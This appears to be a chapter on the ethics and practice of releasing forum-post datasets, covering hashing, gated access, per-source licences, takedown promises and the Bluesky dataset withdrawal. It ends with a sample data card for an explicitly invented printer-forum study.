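If a collector publishes only links or identifiers, readers fetch the text from the forum, so deleted posts disappear for them without the collector doing anything. But the vendor can also remove evidence, as Apple did when it removed threads about the iPhone 4. If a forum closes to visitors without an account, as Bouma's did, most readers can no longer check the posts.

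Publishing identifiers also means that readers must copy the posts themselves. If ten teams each want to check 10,000 posts, they must fetch them separately, which puts ten times the load on the forum. On a forum with the Discourse template's terms, each team would break the ban on scripts unless the operator agreed.

HackerSignal includes text hashes for its Discourse posts, and Ampel and Samtani have also released their collection code. So a reader can open a post, clean the text in the same way, hash it and see whether it has changed since it was collected.

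If a vendor deletes a thread and a customer has saved a copy, a matching hash would show that the copy was the text Ampel and Samtani had recorded, provided their record can be trusted. Hashing protects privacy less well when posts are very short, because someone could guess a reply like "thanks, that worked" by hashing common phrases. About a fifth of the documents in HackerSignal have fewer than eight words.

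### Sharing with people who ask

Under gated access, people must request the data and the publisher decides whether to approve them. Ampel and Samtani wanted to test DarkBERT, a language model for dark web text, but they didn't get access before their deadline, so they left the model out of their comparison. A vendor that gated its own forum data could similarly keep out critics by responding slowly to their requests.

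When a poster deletes a post, the publisher of a gated dataset can at least notify the recipients, because it knows who they are. Whether they must act on the notice depends on the terms they agreed to when they applied for access.

The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, a university research group, shares its archive of underground forums with academics who first sign a data-use agreement meant to prevent misuse. *CrimeBB* (2018) introduced the archive with 48 million posts. By 2025, it had grown to more than 129 million posts from 40 forums, according to Pankow, Hutchings and Clayton (2025) in *A ten-year review of the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre*. Across all its datasets, the Centre had agreements with 473 scholars at 109 institutions in 31 countries.

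Restricted sharing has not stopped people from using the Centre's data. Pankow and colleagues found 131 publications that drew on it, 39% of them from researchers outside the Centre. Some users complained of administrative delays, and the review recommends simpler licensing. The Centre was reviewing itself, and only 44 of the 452 people invited completed the survey, so the review may understate users' frustration.

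The agreement forbids recipients to pass on raw posts or user profiles. Amadou and colleagues therefore published only the payment addresses, with their categories and dates, and they paraphrased the examples in their paper. Other academics can check the classification against the posts if they also sign the agreement. Everyone else can check only the payments, which are public on the blockchain.

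This way of sharing suits a vendor forum fairly well if the agreement is also open to people outside academia, because customers, journalists or the vendor's engineers may have the most reason to check a study of faults.

### Releasing each source on its own terms

Ampel and Samtani sorted their sources by what each allows. They release the full text from 5 sources with public-domain or open licences. They include the text from another 9 for research but forbid commercial reuse. For 13 more, including the Discourse forums, they release only metadata or pointers.

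Each row records which of these rules applies, so developers can filter out text they may not use commercially. This matters because the dataset's general label is CC BY 4.0, which allows commercial use. Ampel and Samtani state that a source's own terms override the label, but someone who searches Hugging Face by licence may not see that statement.

The same method would work inside a single forum. On the Rust forum, a collector could label each post with its licence, either MIT and Apache or BY-NC-SA, depending on its date. On a vendor forum without a public licence, a collector could publish the text of staff posts if the vendor agreed and give only pointers to customers' posts. Outsiders could then check the staff posts immediately but would have to visit the forum to check the others. If a customer deleted a post, new readers could no longer retrieve it, but a deleted staff post would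 remain in every copy of the dataset.

### Takedown promises

Brach and colleagues make one of the more specific promises about removal. People can send requests to a support address, and the team will acknowledge them within 24 hours. If it accepts a request, it will remove the material in a new release within 30 days, and also from a smaller training dataset derived from the main one.

The team promises to remove data if people email to ask, but this puts the work on people who have probably never heard of the dataset. The team scanned its rows and found what looked like people's names in 43.3% of them. It also found strings in the format of passwords or access keys in at least 52 rows, and left them in without testing whether any were valid. Deleting those 52 rows out of 93,695 before publication would have taken almost no effort and protected people who will never ask for removal.

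A new release doesn't necessarily remove the old one. Hugging Face keeps a history of changes, so a row missing from the latest version may still be available in an earlier one unless the publisher deletes that version too. Researchers have good reason to keep old versions, since others need the same data to reproduce a result. Brach and colleagues, for example, name the exact version behind their results. A collector could resolve this conflict by deleting the withdrawn rows from every version and publishing how many it removed.

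It is harder to remove posts from copies that other people have made. HackerSignal includes about 3.1 million posts from an older public collection of dark web forums. If Ampel and Samtani removed one of those posts from HackerSignal, it would stay in the older collection, and they wouldn't know to remove a post deleted there unless somebody told them.

Even signed agreements don't solve this completely. When the Cambridge centre emailed its past and present data users to invite them to take the survey, 74 of the 452 emails bounced. If those emails had been requests to delete a post, about one in six would not have arrived. An agreement should therefore name a second contact at the institution who is likely to stay when a student leaves.

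Most takedown promises also do not cover trained models. Brach and colleagues released a small language model trained on part of their data, but their promise covers only the datasets. They could retrain the model after each batch of removals with little computation, since they trained it on about 25,000 examples with a single graphics processor. However, retraining would not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

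### The Bluesky posts

The best-known withdrawal of a dataset of public posts involved Bluesky, a social network that publishes all its users' posts in an open feed. On 26 November 2024 Daniel van Strien, a machine learning librarian at Hugging Face, uploaded a million of those posts for research, along with the identities of the people who posted them. He removed the data and apologised the next day, according to Silicon Republic's *Bluesky dataset for AI training removed from Hugging Face* (2024).

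Hundreds of people replied angrily to van Strien's announcement of the dataset. Yan's *A Spark of the Anti-AI Backlash (on Bluesky)* describes accusations of theft, calls for legal action and death threats. In his apology, van Strien wrote that his approach "violated principles of transparency and consent in data collection". beSpacific's *Two Hundred Million Bluesky posts scrapped by 2 different groups* records that the dataset's card stayed online with a note explaining that he had removed the data because of the pushback. Keeping the card online is good practice, because anyone who follows an old link learns what happened.

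The protest worked on van Strien but stopped almost no one else. 404 Media's *Your Bluesky Posts Are Probably In A Bunch of Datasets Now* found that other people soon uploaded datasets of 2 million, 8 million and 298 million posts, some of them apparently to annoy the protesters. The person who uploaded the largest mocked objectors on its page and told them not to post if they didn't want to be recorded. At least six similar datasets were also on Hugging Face.

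Bluesky said it was "exploring methods for consent". Its developer guidelines already required services to let users delete their content, and people quoted that rule on the page for the 2-million-post copy. 404 Media contrasts these uploads with a study from earlier that year, whose 235 million posts were anonymised and came with instructions for opting out.

Van Strien was easy to hold responsible because he used his own name, announced the dataset where posters would see it and listened to them. The people who uploaded larger copies afterwards did less of this and kept their data online. If collectors conclude that openness mainly attracts abuse, they will write shorter dataset cards or publish anonymously, which would leave posters worse off.

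Julep's dataset had appeared on the same site almost nine months earlier and seems to have drawn no comparable protest. This may be because support posts are less personal than social media posts, but posters may also not have known about the dataset. A notice on the forum would have shown which explanation was right.

### A card for an invented dataset

The card below describes an invented study of the support forum of Pellworth, an invented maker of label printers. The researchers publish counts openly but share the posts only under an agreement. They treat posts that users deleted themselves differently from posts that moderators deleted, so that the company can't erase evidence of faults.

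> Pellworth printer faults, version 1.1 (2 November 2026), was made to count the faults that customers reported after each software update. A university team made the dataset with public research money, and Pellworth did not pay for it or approve the results. It covers 4,180 threads with 21,900 posts, written between 1 March 2022 and 30 June 2026, but threads deleted before July 2026 are missing. A script requested the forum's ".json" pages on 6 and 7 July 2026, once every five seconds. The forum's terms of 12 January 2026 forbid scripts without permission, which Pellworth gave in writing on 18 June, and copies of both documents come with the data. The team announced the study on the forum on 22 June and excluded the posts of nine members who asked to be left out. Two people sorted 600 posts into 14 kinds of fault and agreed on 88%. A language model labelled the rest and matched the human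 label in 83% of a separate sample of 300. The public file gives monthly counts of each fault under CC BY 4.0, with any count below five shown as "fewer than five". The restricted file contains the text, number and label of each post, and is available to anyone who needs to check the results and signs an agreement not to share it. Authors keep the copyright in their posts. The restricted file has no usernames or author codes, but a reader can find an author by looking up the post on the forum. A filter removed email addresses, phone numbers and access keys, but in a check of 500 posts it had missed a name or workplace in 11. The dataset must not be used to identify or contact posters, judge an individual employee, or train a model that generates text. Removal requests go to the address on the project page with a link to the post. The team replies within 7 days, deletes the post within 14,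 and then tells everyone who holds the restricted file, who must confirm deletion within another 14 days. Pellworth also sends a monthly list showing who deleted each post from the forum. The team removes posts that authors deleted and keeps those that moderators deleted, unless the author objects. It applies removals to every version of the restricted file and publishes the number of posts removed, but leaves the public counts unchanged. The team will delete the restricted file on 31 December 2029 and require everyone who holds a copy to do the same.
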